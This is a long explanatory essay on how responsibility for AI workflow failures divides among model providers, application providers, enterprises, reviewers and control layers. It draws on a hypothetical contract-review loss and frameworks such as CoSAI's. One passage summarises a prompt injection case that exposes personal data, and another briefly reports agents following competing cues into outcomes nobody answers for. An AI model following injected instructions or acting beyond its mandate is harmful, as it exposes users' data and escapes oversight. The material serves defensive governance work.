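# Who Answers for What in Governed AI Workflows: Model Provider, Application, Enterprise and Human Reviewer

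## The five parties and the four decisions they divide

A governed AI workflow is a business routine, such as reviewing contracts or screening job applicants, in which an AI system does much of the work and people or other software check the results before they take effect. Usually one firm supplies the AI model, another builds the product around it, and the organisation that uses the product adds its own documents, rules and staff. When a result is wrong, several parties have usually contributed to the error, and lawyers, regulators and engineers disagree about which of them should answer for it.

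The arrangement is already common in legal work. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, builds on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Harvey's strategic evolution* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company counted more than 100,000 lawyers in 1,500 organisations as users by May 2026.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's legal department reviews supplier contracts with an application that runs on another company's model. A third firm supplies a control layer, separate software that holds any contract worth more than 250,000 euros until a lawyer approves it. The manufacturer's policy requires a lawyer to approve smaller contracts too.

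### The parties

| Party | What it supplies | Information it has | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A general-purpose model | The model's test results and known weaknesses, but little about its eventual uses | The model, and with it every product that relies on it |
| Application provider | Instructions, data connections, checks and screens for one kind of work | How the product works and what each update alters | The instructions and checks, and often the choice of model |
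| Enterprise | The purpose, the documents, the staff and the access rights | Its own business and what a mistake would cost | The mandate, the permissions, the staffing, and whether to use the product at all |
| Reviewer | A decision on one item at a time | The item, and whatever the screen shows beside it | That item, by approving, amending or rejecting it |
| Control layer | Automatic enforcement of rules, and a log | Only the data that pass through it | Whether a step goes ahead |

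Most of the problems arise because the parties hold different information. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that model developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while the enterprise knows the use but may never hear of the failures. The company between them is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet it adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs. They add that a risk may stay hidden from the enterprise because a supplier keeps it confidential, because a supplier does not know that it created the risk, or because the risk arises only from the interaction of two suppliers' parts and so appears only once the system is in use.

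The reviewer and the control layer, unlike the other three parties, are not companies. The reviewer is normally an employee of the enterprise and has limited power over how the work is organised. The control layer is software, so it can stop a contract but cannot answer for anything. The parties who could answer for it are the firm that sells it and whoever wrote its rules. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of the drug company MSD, which is building such a layer into the gateway through which its AI traffic passes. MSD will wait until the layer is running before it gives more autonomy to its agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps, using tools, without a human command for each one.

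One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that builds its own agents is both application provider and enterprise. In April 2026, the law firm Freshfields signed an agreement with Anthropic to develop legal applications together, which leaves little for a separate application provider to do.

### The decisions

The first of the four decisions that the parties divide is setting the mandate, which states what the system may do, for what purpose, within which limits, and who may change them. IMDA assigns this decision to an organisation's leaders, who choose the permitted uses and the data that agents may access. A mandate can be set out in a policy document, in the instructions that the application sends to the model, or in access permissions, but these are not equally reliable. IMDA prefers permissions because an agent told not to use a tool may still use it, whereas an agent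 without access to the tool cannot.

Making the judgment means working out what is true of the item and what should follow, for example whether a clause is normal for this sort of contract. At the manufacturer, the application supplies the questions and the model reads the text. Some organisations confine AI to this stage. Bank of Singapore's agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from, but human reviewers validate the memo and the agents have no authority to make decisions.

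Approval is the decision that lets one output or action take effect. IMDA describes a range of settings, from a human who approves every action to one who only audits afterwards. In between, the agent stops for approval at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The manufacturer's 250,000-euro threshold is one such checkpoint. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied 121 documents that govern AI coding tools, including product manuals, platform controls and terms of service. An approval in those systems records that a party with authority took an action that the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. Their material is about software, but an approval button in a contract-review product has the same limitation.

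Oversight means watching the whole process over time, with the power to correct or halt it. A reviewer looks at one contract at a time. Someone who oversees the process looks at how often reviewers overrule the AI and how long they take, both of which IMDA suggests monitoring, or at whether the results shifted after an update. The pattern across many approvals can show that reviewers aren't reading the contracts, even when each approval looks reasonable.

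PwC Singapore has assigned these jobs explicitly for a tool that drafts sections of internal reports. A use-case owner confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A risk team advises on controls, the unit that built the tool maintains it and watches for changes in the model, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. All of them work for the same firm, so a manager can settle whose job something was. When the jobs are split between separate companies, the companies have to settle that by contract.

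### The contract that went wrong

The invented manufacturer signs a 90,000-euro supplier contract with an uncapped liability clause, which sets no limit on what the manufacturer may have to pay. The clause costs the manufacturer 400,000 euros.

Every party contributed to the loss. The mandate was to "accept standard terms", but it didn't define which terms were standard. An update to the application had removed the check for liability caps. The model misread the clause. The lawyer approved sixty contracts that day, which allows at most eight minutes each in an eight-hour day. The control layer checked only contract value, so the 90,000-euro contract passed. Contract value is a poor measure of risk when liability is uncapped, and the loss here was more than four times that value.

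### Responsible, accountable and liable

Arguments about such a case often go wrong because "who is responsible?" can mean three things. Someone is responsible if they have the task of doing something. Someone is accountable if they must answer for whether it was done properly, no matter who did it. Someone is liable if they have a legal duty to pay or suffer a penalty when harm results.

Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. A clerk who types figures into a company's tax return is responsible for typing them correctly, but the finance director answers to the board for the return, and the company owes any penalty for errors. A hospital's chief executive may have to explain a failed operation to an inquiry, even though they did not perform it and do not personally owe the patient anything. In Germany, the keeper of a car can owe damages for a crash that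 happened while a friend was driving, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

Usage of "accountability" and "responsibility" varies. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its AI principles, calls the terms "closely related yet different" and uses "responsibility" partly for the causal link between an actor and an outcome. In that sense, all five parties to the contract would share responsibility, which may be true but does little to show which party answers for which decision.

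Accountability also requires someone to answer to. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can demand explanations, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. The actor need not have caused the harm. Society may choose a company officer because of the officer's rank, wealth or ability to explain. This freedom to choose is dangerous when the person chosen has little power. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems".

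### Many hands

The difficulty of picking one responsible party out of many is much older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever stands at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to examine individuals, asking whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion.

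Responsibility then depends largely on which excuses one accepts. People in organisations often say that somebody else would have done the same. In *Designing Responsibility*, a later restatement, Thompson (2017) replies that if this excuse clears one person, it clears everyone else too, so nobody is responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, but executives who foresaw that a kind of slip was likely are still responsible even if they did not foresee the particular one.

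Even so, Thompson concedes that the faults of all the individuals involved can add up to far less than the harm. To address this gap, he proposes naming overseers in advance, with the knowledge and independence to monitor how the organisation works and the duty to make or recommend changes. If they fail, "we will know whom to blame". He admits the irony that his solution involves even more people.

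The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which she later revisited with Cooper and colleagues. She found many hands at four levels: no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules and borrow code from outside, finished systems depend on other systems, and sometimes the hardware is at fault instead of the code. As a result, she wrote, the most visible causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". In the manufacturer's case, the lawyer's click came last, but another company had already decided to drop the check for liability caps.

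Nissenbaum also described a barrier she called ownership without liability, in which software firms keep the rights to their products but disclaim liability for the consequences in their licence terms. Machine learning has since added another layer to the problem of many hands, because an application now contains a model that many people designed for general use, not for the customer's particular purpose. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm through those layers as a solvable technical problem.

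### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can leave no one to blame, whereas the problem of many hands leaves too many candidates. Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do. A person who burns down a house with a candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

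A machine that learns while in use disrupts this division. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building, so the maker could not have predicted the failure, and nobody else had enough control to prevent it. Matthias did not think a human checker would solve the problem. Discussing a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist, he remarked that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. A governed workflow relies on the opposite assumption, that a lawyer can check a contract much faster than review it from scratch.

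Part of the argument does not apply to the manufacturer, because the model in a contract-review product normally changes only when a company decides to ship an update. The point about unpredictability still applies, since no one could have known beforehand that the model would misread this clause. Whether that excuses anybody depends on how much foresight responsibility requires. Thompson would ask only whether errors of that kind were likely, and anyone who sells or buys a language model knows that they are. Matthias considered a similar reply and rejected it, arguing that a statistic about a machine's reliability is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

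Thompson seems right when somebody could have acted on the statistic, say by adding a check or giving reviewers more time. When nobody could have, Matthias's gap is real. Reed and colleagues suspect there will be more such cases, because agents choose their own means to a goal and can behave in ways their users did not foresee.

### Five views

Five views compete over how to divide the work and the blame:

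1. Each component of the system should have one accountable party, as in a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.
2. The enterprise that puts the system to use should answer for what it does, which is close to the position that *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found in the terms of service of AI coding tools, where users bear responsibility for the output however much of the work an agent did.
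3. Legal duties should follow control along the supply chain, an approach that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds in the EU's AI Act, with its separate obligations for model providers, system providers and deployers (the Act's name for enterprises that use a system).
4. The professional who approves an output should answer for it as if it were that person's own work.
5. A separate control layer should enforce the mandate, so that safety does not rest on the model's accuracy or the reviewer's attention.

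## One accountable party for each component

Supporters of the first view think "who answers for the contract?" is too broad a question. The manufacturer's loss had several causes, each in a part of the system that somebody had built or was running. If the parties agree in advance on one owner for every part, after a loss they only have to find out which parts failed.

The single-owner rule comes from business management. Companies often draw up a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explains that any number of people may be responsible for an activity, but only the one person with "yes or no authority" over it is accountable.

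The main argument for having one accountable party is that two owners can each assume the other is looking after a safeguard. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns that collective involvement can become an "accountability vacuum" and recommends a matrix that names an owner for everything from model design to redress for users. Having a single owner also makes clear whose budget pays for the safeguard and whom a customer should ask for proof that it works. But the owner needs real power. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) reserves the term "responsibility anchor" for a person or role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk in a piece of software, which excludes a release manager who can't refuse a release.

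Dividing the system into layers also seems fair. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), owning a deployed system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. The manufacturer can't retrain the model, and the model provider can't see how the manufacturer's lawyers work. Making each answer only for its own layer addresses Matthias's worry about learning machines, that people would have to answer for things they had no power to change. The scheme also resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers before anything goes wrong.

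### From cloud computing to AI

The layered version of the idea developed in cloud computing, where companies run their software on a supplier's machines. Early customers often believed that the supplier handled all security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). Amazon's cloud business corrected them by dividing the responsibility, and AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* still uses that division. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware and basic software, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud.

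How Amazon and the customer divide responsibility depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual server has to install security updates for its operating system. A customer who only stores files with Amazon leaves that job to Amazon, but still decides who may open the files. Some duties are labelled "shared", but each party does a separate job. In patching, for instance, Amazon fixes its infrastructure and the customer fixes its own operating systems and applications. Fitzmaurice, in *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, notes that the shared responsibility model creates difficulties when one incident affects both sides.

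Microsoft adapted the scheme to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that uses the model, and how people use it. Security duties generally go to whoever performs the task. Microsoft advises companies to start with ready-made AI products because these leave the customer with the least to do.

### The CoSAI framework

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), expands three-layer schemes such as Microsoft's to five layers and adds the rule that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". CoSAI's board approved the framework on 26 May. Contributors came from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others.

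| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Permitted uses, regulation, acceptance of risk | Enterprise | AI policy, risk register, training records |
| Information | Data that the system uses and produces, and who may see them | Enterprise and model provider | Privacy assessments, descriptions of datasets |
| Application | The product, its tools and its safety checks | Application provider and agent platform provider | Safety tests, override tests, agent logs |
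| Platform | The infrastructure and services that run the model | Cloud platform provider and model provider | Independent security audits, guardrail settings |
| Model provider | Training and supply of the model | Model provider | Model documentation, results of simulated attacks |

Several kinds of firm can work within one layer, so CoSAI also defines eight "personas", or roles. Model providers train the model, and data providers supply data for training or use. Platform providers supply the computing infrastructure, while a separate model-serving role is responsible for running the model securely. Agentic platform providers supply the software that lets agents plan and use tools. Application developers, called application providers in the manufacturer's case, build the product. The enterprise usually fills the last two roles, which are the system's users and the governance staff who set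 the rules, keep the risk register and assign accountability across the layers.

Each party's share of responsibility depends on what the enterprise buys. With a ready-made application, the supplier designs the product and its safety systems, while the customer sets business rules, governs its data and trains its staff. A customer who buys access to a platform builds both the application and its safety systems. CoSAI treats platforms for agents as a variant in which the customer defines the agents' workflows and limits, and the supplier provides the means to coordinate and override them. If the customer buys only infrastructure, the supplier provides computers, storage and networks, and the customer is accountable for everything that runs on them, including the safety of the model. CoSAI's detailed tables are easier to use than its summary chart, which marks the supplier's side "provider-managed"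 in every cell, even where the customer's side reads "customer-owned".

Those tables break the layers into components and mark each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. The first three rows below come from them. CoSAI's text describes human override, a person's ability to step in and stop an agent.

| Component | Model provider | Cloud platform provider | Agent platform provider | Application provider | Enterprise |
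|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application design | Not involved | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Content filtering | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |
| User training | Support | Support | Support | Responsible | Accountable |
| Human override | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Responsible (builds it) | Accountable (sets policy and trains staff) |

Some of these marks are odd. The enterprise is responsible for designing an application that it buys ready-made, and the model provider is accountable for filtering content even though only the enterprise knows what its business can't tolerate. Although technology suppliers wrote much of the framework, it makes suppliers accountable for ten of the 17 components in the matrices and the enterprise for seven.

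CoSAI assigns ownership of prompts, the texts a system sends to the model, in a separate chart. The customer always owns the user's request, and the model provider always owns the model's built-in safety instructions. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for the task, belongs to the application provider in a ready-made product and to the customer otherwise. The prompts an agent uses to plan its steps and call its tools belong to the application provider in a ready-made product, to the agent platform provider on a platform, and to the customer on raw infrastructure.

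Responsibility for the documents a system retrieves to inform its answers is the least settled. The customer is responsible for them on raw infrastructure, responsibility is "shared" on a platform, and the application provider is responsible in a ready-made product. That last assignment would make the application provider accountable for the manufacturer's list of preferred clauses, even though the manufacturer's lawyers wrote it and only they can correct it.

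### Tracing an attack through the layers

CoSAI's main worked example is a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the model reads and the model follows them. The attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database.

Four parties are accountable for different safeguards. The model provider is accountable for how easily the model falls for such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another so the damage can't spread. The application provider is accountable for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The enterprise is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and keeping an incident response plan.

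The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) contrasts this, in its announcement of the framework, with the usual aftermath, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. When each safeguard has an owner, each party has something specific to inspect and repair. The method won't necessarily identify a single culprit, because an attack of this kind may succeed only when several safeguards fail together, but a list of repairs is more useful to an engineer who has to get the chatbot running again.

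### Autonomy levels and evidence

Agents make responsibility harder to divide, because the more steps they take alone, the less control a user has over each one. CoSAI therefore adapts the scale car engineers use for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | What the human does | Example | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All the work, with information from the system | Search | Enterprise |
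| L1 | Starts each action | Code completion | Enterprise |
| L2 | Approves each plan before the agent carries it out | Document drafting | Application provider |
| L3 | Watches the agent work within set limits | Automated testing | Application provider |
| L4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application provider and agent platform provider |
| L5 | Reviews the results afterwards | Research agents | Application provider and agent platform provider |

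At the upper levels, the enterprise remains accountable for the agent's operating limits and for the rules on when people step in. CoSAI suggests five tiers of intervention, from an automated nudge when an agent crosses a minor threshold to an emergency shutdown on an executive's authority. For a safety violation, an incident commander should be able to halt the agent within about ten seconds.

More autonomous systems also require more evidence. At L0 and L1, ordinary logs and a list of permitted tools are enough. At L2 and L3, the enterprise must collect evidence that the approval process or the guardrails work and test the override every quarter. Agents at L4 and L5 need a kill-switch test every month or after each deployment. *LAAF* (2026), another layered scheme, also links each party to the records it can use to answer for its part, such as published test results for the model provider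 and logs for the application provider.

Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that naming owners achieves little unless outsiders verify their work, as auditors do for cloud companies. CoSAI expects an independent security audit from cloud and agent platform providers, but its minimum for model providers is documents and test results they can prepare themselves.

### The AI Controls Matrix

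The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts more weight on verification. Its AI Controls Matrix lists specific safeguards and procedures, called controls. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the matrix has 247 controls in 18 domains, with separate guidance for model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers, cloud service providers and AI customers. A company can assess itself with a 320-question form and then seek certification from an outside auditor.

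The same control can require quite different work from different parties. For example, one control requires audits that focus on the largest risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) direct the provider to examine the security of its connections, the checks on inputs and outputs, and the protection of users. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) direct customers to verify the provider's assurances and judge the system against their own risk tolerance. Customers should also monitor output quality and document where the provider's duties end and their own begin.

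CoSAI wants a single accountable party to prevent overlaps, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance builds overlaps into its AI Controls Matrix. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reports that the matrix gives some controls to one owner and marks others as shared. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also requires auditors to confirm that customers don't rely solely on their providers' audits.

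Duplication costs money, but it lets a second party notice the first party's mistakes. If the manufacturer's staff had monitored the application's outputs, they might have seen that warnings about liability caps had stopped. A defender of the single-owner rule can accept this duplication by treating the provider's test and the customer's test as separate checks, each with one owner.

### Where the single-owner rule strains

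CoSAI applies its rule of one accountable party consistently to components but not to layers. All 17 rows of its component matrices name exactly one party, while its evidence table names two for the information, application and platform layers. The best defense of this difference is that the rule applies only to components. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, the security practitioner Chuvala (2026) met the same problem with applications that run on one company's servers and call a model on another's. Chuvala divided the activity into smaller parts, so that one vendor answers for keeping the application running and the other for keeping the model available. Amazon applies the same logic to patching.

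Dividing a workflow into smaller components works for failures inside one component, but less well when two sound components interact badly. Reed and colleagues argue that when several actors contribute to an outcome, assigning all responsibility for it to one of them is incoherent. They would divide responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also proposes degrees of responsibility, based on how specifically each party intended the output.

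Someone who accepts either proposal for assigning blame after a failure could still want one party to be responsible beforehand for how the components work together. A company can make one party accountable for testing the whole system after any supplier's update. CoSAI's matrices have no row for this testing (integration security is the closest), but the framework doesn't prevent an enterprise from adding one.

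The "shared accountability" at L4 and L5 is harder to eliminate by dividing the system into components. CoSAI's announcement gives the example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts. The agent platform provider answers for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application provider for the guardrails on what it may agree to, and the enterprise for the business rules. But the agent may still agree to something foolish when all three work as specified. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents tried to satisfy competing cues from the people around them, even when this led to outcomes for which no single person could reasonably claim responsibility.

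*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) generalises the problem by proving, within a formal model of people and AI agents acting together, that no arrangement can meet all of its conditions for accountability above a computable threshold of autonomy. One of these conditions is that responsibility for every type of outcome be fully allocated. Companies can still name an accountable party by agreement, much as German law holds a car's keeper liable without fault. The single-owner rule can therefore still apply at high autonomy, but the fairness argument no longer supports it, because the owner answers for more than it controlled. CoSAI leaves the choice open and advises enterprises to get contractual commitments from agent platform providers at L5.

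At L2, the application provider is accountable for the agent's behaviour, even though a human approves each plan before the agent acts. This makes sense because the provider decides how the agent forms its plan and what the reviewer sees of it, and an approval is worth little if the screen leaves out the important part. The provider can also correct a fault for every customer at once. Its accountability for the agent's behaviour need not include the decision to approve, which can remain the reviewer's responsibility.

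CoSAI does not make anyone responsible for the approval decision. A reviewer fits the persona of a system user, who has to follow the usage policies, limit the data they enter and report anomalies, but does not have to check the output.

The boundary between L1 and L2, where accountability shifts from one party to another, is also unclear. CoSAI justifies the enterprise's accountability at L0 and L1 by saying that every operation requires "explicit human initiation or approval", which is just as true at L2. Chuvala, applying the scale within weeks of its publication, assigned L1 to a single action that a human reviews beforehand and L2 to review of finished output. An enterprise and its supplier could easily disagree about a product's level, and each would benefit from the reading that made the other accountable.

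No CoSAI persona quite fits a separate firm that supplies a control layer. The agentic platform provider is a possible fit because it has the main duty for safety controls around an agent's tools. But it also runs the agents and shares accountability for their behaviour at L4, which makes little sense for a firm that checks somebody else's agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) comes closer. It covers firms whose products "integrate and govern models", although that role also combines running the models with controlling them. CoSAI plans to add components in minor versions of its framework, and a persona for independent controllers would be a sensible addition.

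Finally, CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies for failure to law and contract, and advises enterprises to settle them with each supplier. SiliconANGLE's analysts say a model for agents has to establish who can stop an action, who can prove what happened and who pays. CoSAI covers the first two to some extent and omits the third. In its defence, a voluntary industry framework can't impose penalties, and the law differs between countries. A contract can also refer to the matrix instead of defining every duty again. But until a contract does so, the framework leaves Nissenbaum's problem of ownership without liability unsolved.

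### The manufacturer's contract under the framework

Suppose the manufacturer bought its contract-review application ready-made. Two of the causes of its loss then have obvious owners. The application provider is accountable for the application's safety systems, so it answers for the update that removed the check for liability caps. The manufacturer is accountable for training and for the rules on human intervention, so it answers for the lawyer's workload.

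Responsibility for the vague mandate is almost as easy to assign. The manufacturer owns the usage policy and should have defined "standard terms". But if the application provider wrote that phrase into the system prompt, the provider owns the prompt, and the two parties would have to separate responsibility for the wording from responsibility for the policy behind it.

Responsibility for the misread clause is harder to assign. CoSAI makes model providers accountable for validating their models' performance, but it limits its scope to security and excludes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. The exclusion is strange because CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after a chatbot misstated its fares. Chuvala reads the framework as leaving accuracy to the enterprise, which accepts the risk, and to whoever designs the application. The autonomy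 scale also points to the application provider, because a lawyer approves each contract before it takes effect, which puts the system at L2. On either reading, the model provider answers for little more than honestly documenting how often its model makes such mistakes.

In the control layer, the manufacturer probably answers for the 250,000-euro threshold if its own staff chose it. The framework has no place to record whether the supplier recommended contract value as a measure of risk.

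The exercise identifies owners for most of the failures but gives no way to divide the 400,000 euros among them. It might still have prevented the loss if it had led the manufacturer to ask, before signing up, who would tell it when a check disappeared. CoSAI requires model providers to publish information about new versions, but its list of duties for application developers includes nothing similar. Chuvala recommends a contract clause that requires the model provider to announce any change that could affect the customer's own tests, and the manufacturer needed the same clause from its application provider.

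## The enterprise that deploys the system answers for it

Supporters of this view start with the manufacturer instead of the parts of the system. They argue that it answers for the 400,000 euros because it decided to review contracts with AI, chose the product, set the mandate and kept the savings. If a supplier was at fault, the manufacturer can try to recover the money under their contract, but this doesn't change the manufacturer's own responsibility.

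The enterprise chooses what a system is used for, and that use largely determines how dangerous the system is. A model that misreads one clause in a hundred does little harm sorting old contracts into folders but a lot of harm approving new ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, makes a similar point in *Super Intelligence* (2026), its framework for bank examiners. (The title is the US government's new name for AI.) The framework observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also notes that similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and that an accurate model is still risky if a bank misapplies it.

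The enterprise also knows how much harm a mistake would do, and it can decline to use the system. An application provider can improve its product, but it rarely knows enough about one customer's contracts to advise that customer to have its own lawyers handle them instead.

Making the enterprise answer for the result also covers cases where every component works as specified but the outcome is still bad, which were a problem for the single-owner rule. This responsibility gives the enterprise a reason to test how the components work together. Outsiders also benefit. A rejected job applicant knows which company turned them down but not whose model read the application, and the Air Canada passenger could pursue the airline without finding out who built its chatbot.

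### What the contracts provide

Suppliers' contracts already put most of the risk on the customer. The best evidence comes from AI coding tools, whose terms of service are public. For *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Christoph Treude collected 14 policy documents covering nine tools, as they appeared online on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read them independently, sorted the clauses under four headings, and discussed ambiguous ones until they agreed. The headings were ownership, responsibility and liability, data handling, and delegation to automated systems. One provider's terms could fall under several headings. For example, OpenAI's statement that users "own the Output" went under ownership, and its requirement that they evaluate it for accuracy went under responsibility.

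Providers usually gave users whatever rights they had in the output and also made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. GitHub's Copilot terms, for instance, require users to ensure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. The providers differed more on who compensates whom. Several sets of terms include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain kinds of claim.

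| Provider | What the user accepts | Who compensates whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A duty to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate | OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers for some claims about output |
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Use of the service, and of actions it takes, at the user's own risk | Anthropic pays no more than the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Cursor | Responsibility for evaluating the use of any suggestion | The user indemnifies Cursor's maker for unauthorised use, legal violations and submitted content |
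| Replit | That generated code may be wrong or incomplete | The user indemnifies Replit for losses that result from the user's activity |
| JetBrains | Sole responsibility for what the user submits | The user indemnifies JetBrains for claims about inputs and outputs |

A customer loses OpenAI's indemnity by disabling or ignoring the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and the indemnity does not cover beta services. An enterprise relying on it therefore has to know which features its staff have switched off. Anthropic's $100 cap comes from its terms for individuals, and a business would normally sign commercial terms, which can set a different cap.

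Anthropic's terms define "Actions" to include manipulating software, so the user bears the risk of what an agent does as well as what it writes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* considers this arrangement coherent when a person closely supervises an assistant, but less clearly adequate when an agent makes a long series of changes alone. Treude also found that product screens rarely show these duties, and a developer may see them once, when opening an account.

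Farrag and Saber compared the contracts with how the tools work. For four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), they followed nine events in the life of a code change, from assigning the task to putting the code into use. For each event they recorded who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. A second person classified the checking mechanisms without seeing the first person's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.81 on whether a mechanism forces a check and 0.75 on who performs it, though each figure rests on only about a dozen items.

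They found that Cursor's terms conflict with its documentation. The terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, while the documentation describes a product that evaluates them and records the result as an approval. The four tools also differed in how they handle merging new code into the main program. Two require a person to act, one can let an agent approve changes below a risk threshold that a human has set, and one only gives advice. An enterprise could turn on automatic approval and still be responsible under its contract for evaluating the code.

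Farrag and Saber also found no record in the documentation that would show a user had carried out that check. But it is hard to prove that something is missing. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims of this kind and refuted five, so it is safest to apply the finding only to the pages the researchers collected.

The two studies show that enterprises carry most of the risk by contract. They are much weaker evidence that enterprises should carry it, because suppliers wrote the terms, and a supplier with many customers has little reason to offer generous ones. The studies also cover only coding tools, and a law firm or a large manufacturer may negotiate better terms for a contract-review product than a programmer gets by clicking "accept".

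### What regulators expect of the enterprise

Several regulators start from a similar position, though they have less reason than suppliers to favour this view. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that Singapore's IMDA addresses its framework to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to take responsibility.

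IMDA published the framework on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update* identifies the update as version 1.5 and reports that IMDA consulted more than 60 organisations. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update adds case studies and advice on third-party agents, several agents working together, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The framework is a guide to good practice, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. It sets out duties for deployers because it is written for them, which does not imply that IMDA thinks suppliers owe nothing.

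American bank regulators have dealt with bought-in models for much longer. The OCC issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, and in 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued general guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. People still cite SR 11-7 in discussions of AI, but the Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

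The new text keeps the old principle for vendor products. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but a bank should still understand how the product works and what data went into it. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate the product. The bank should then keep comparing the product's outputs with actual outcomes to see whether it remains accurate and suits its purpose.

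However, SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they are too new and changing too quickly. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves.

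The omission hardly changes who answers for the system, though the complaint about the help banks receive is fair. For anything outside the guidance, the Federal Reserve expects a bank to rely on its own risk management to decide which controls it needs.

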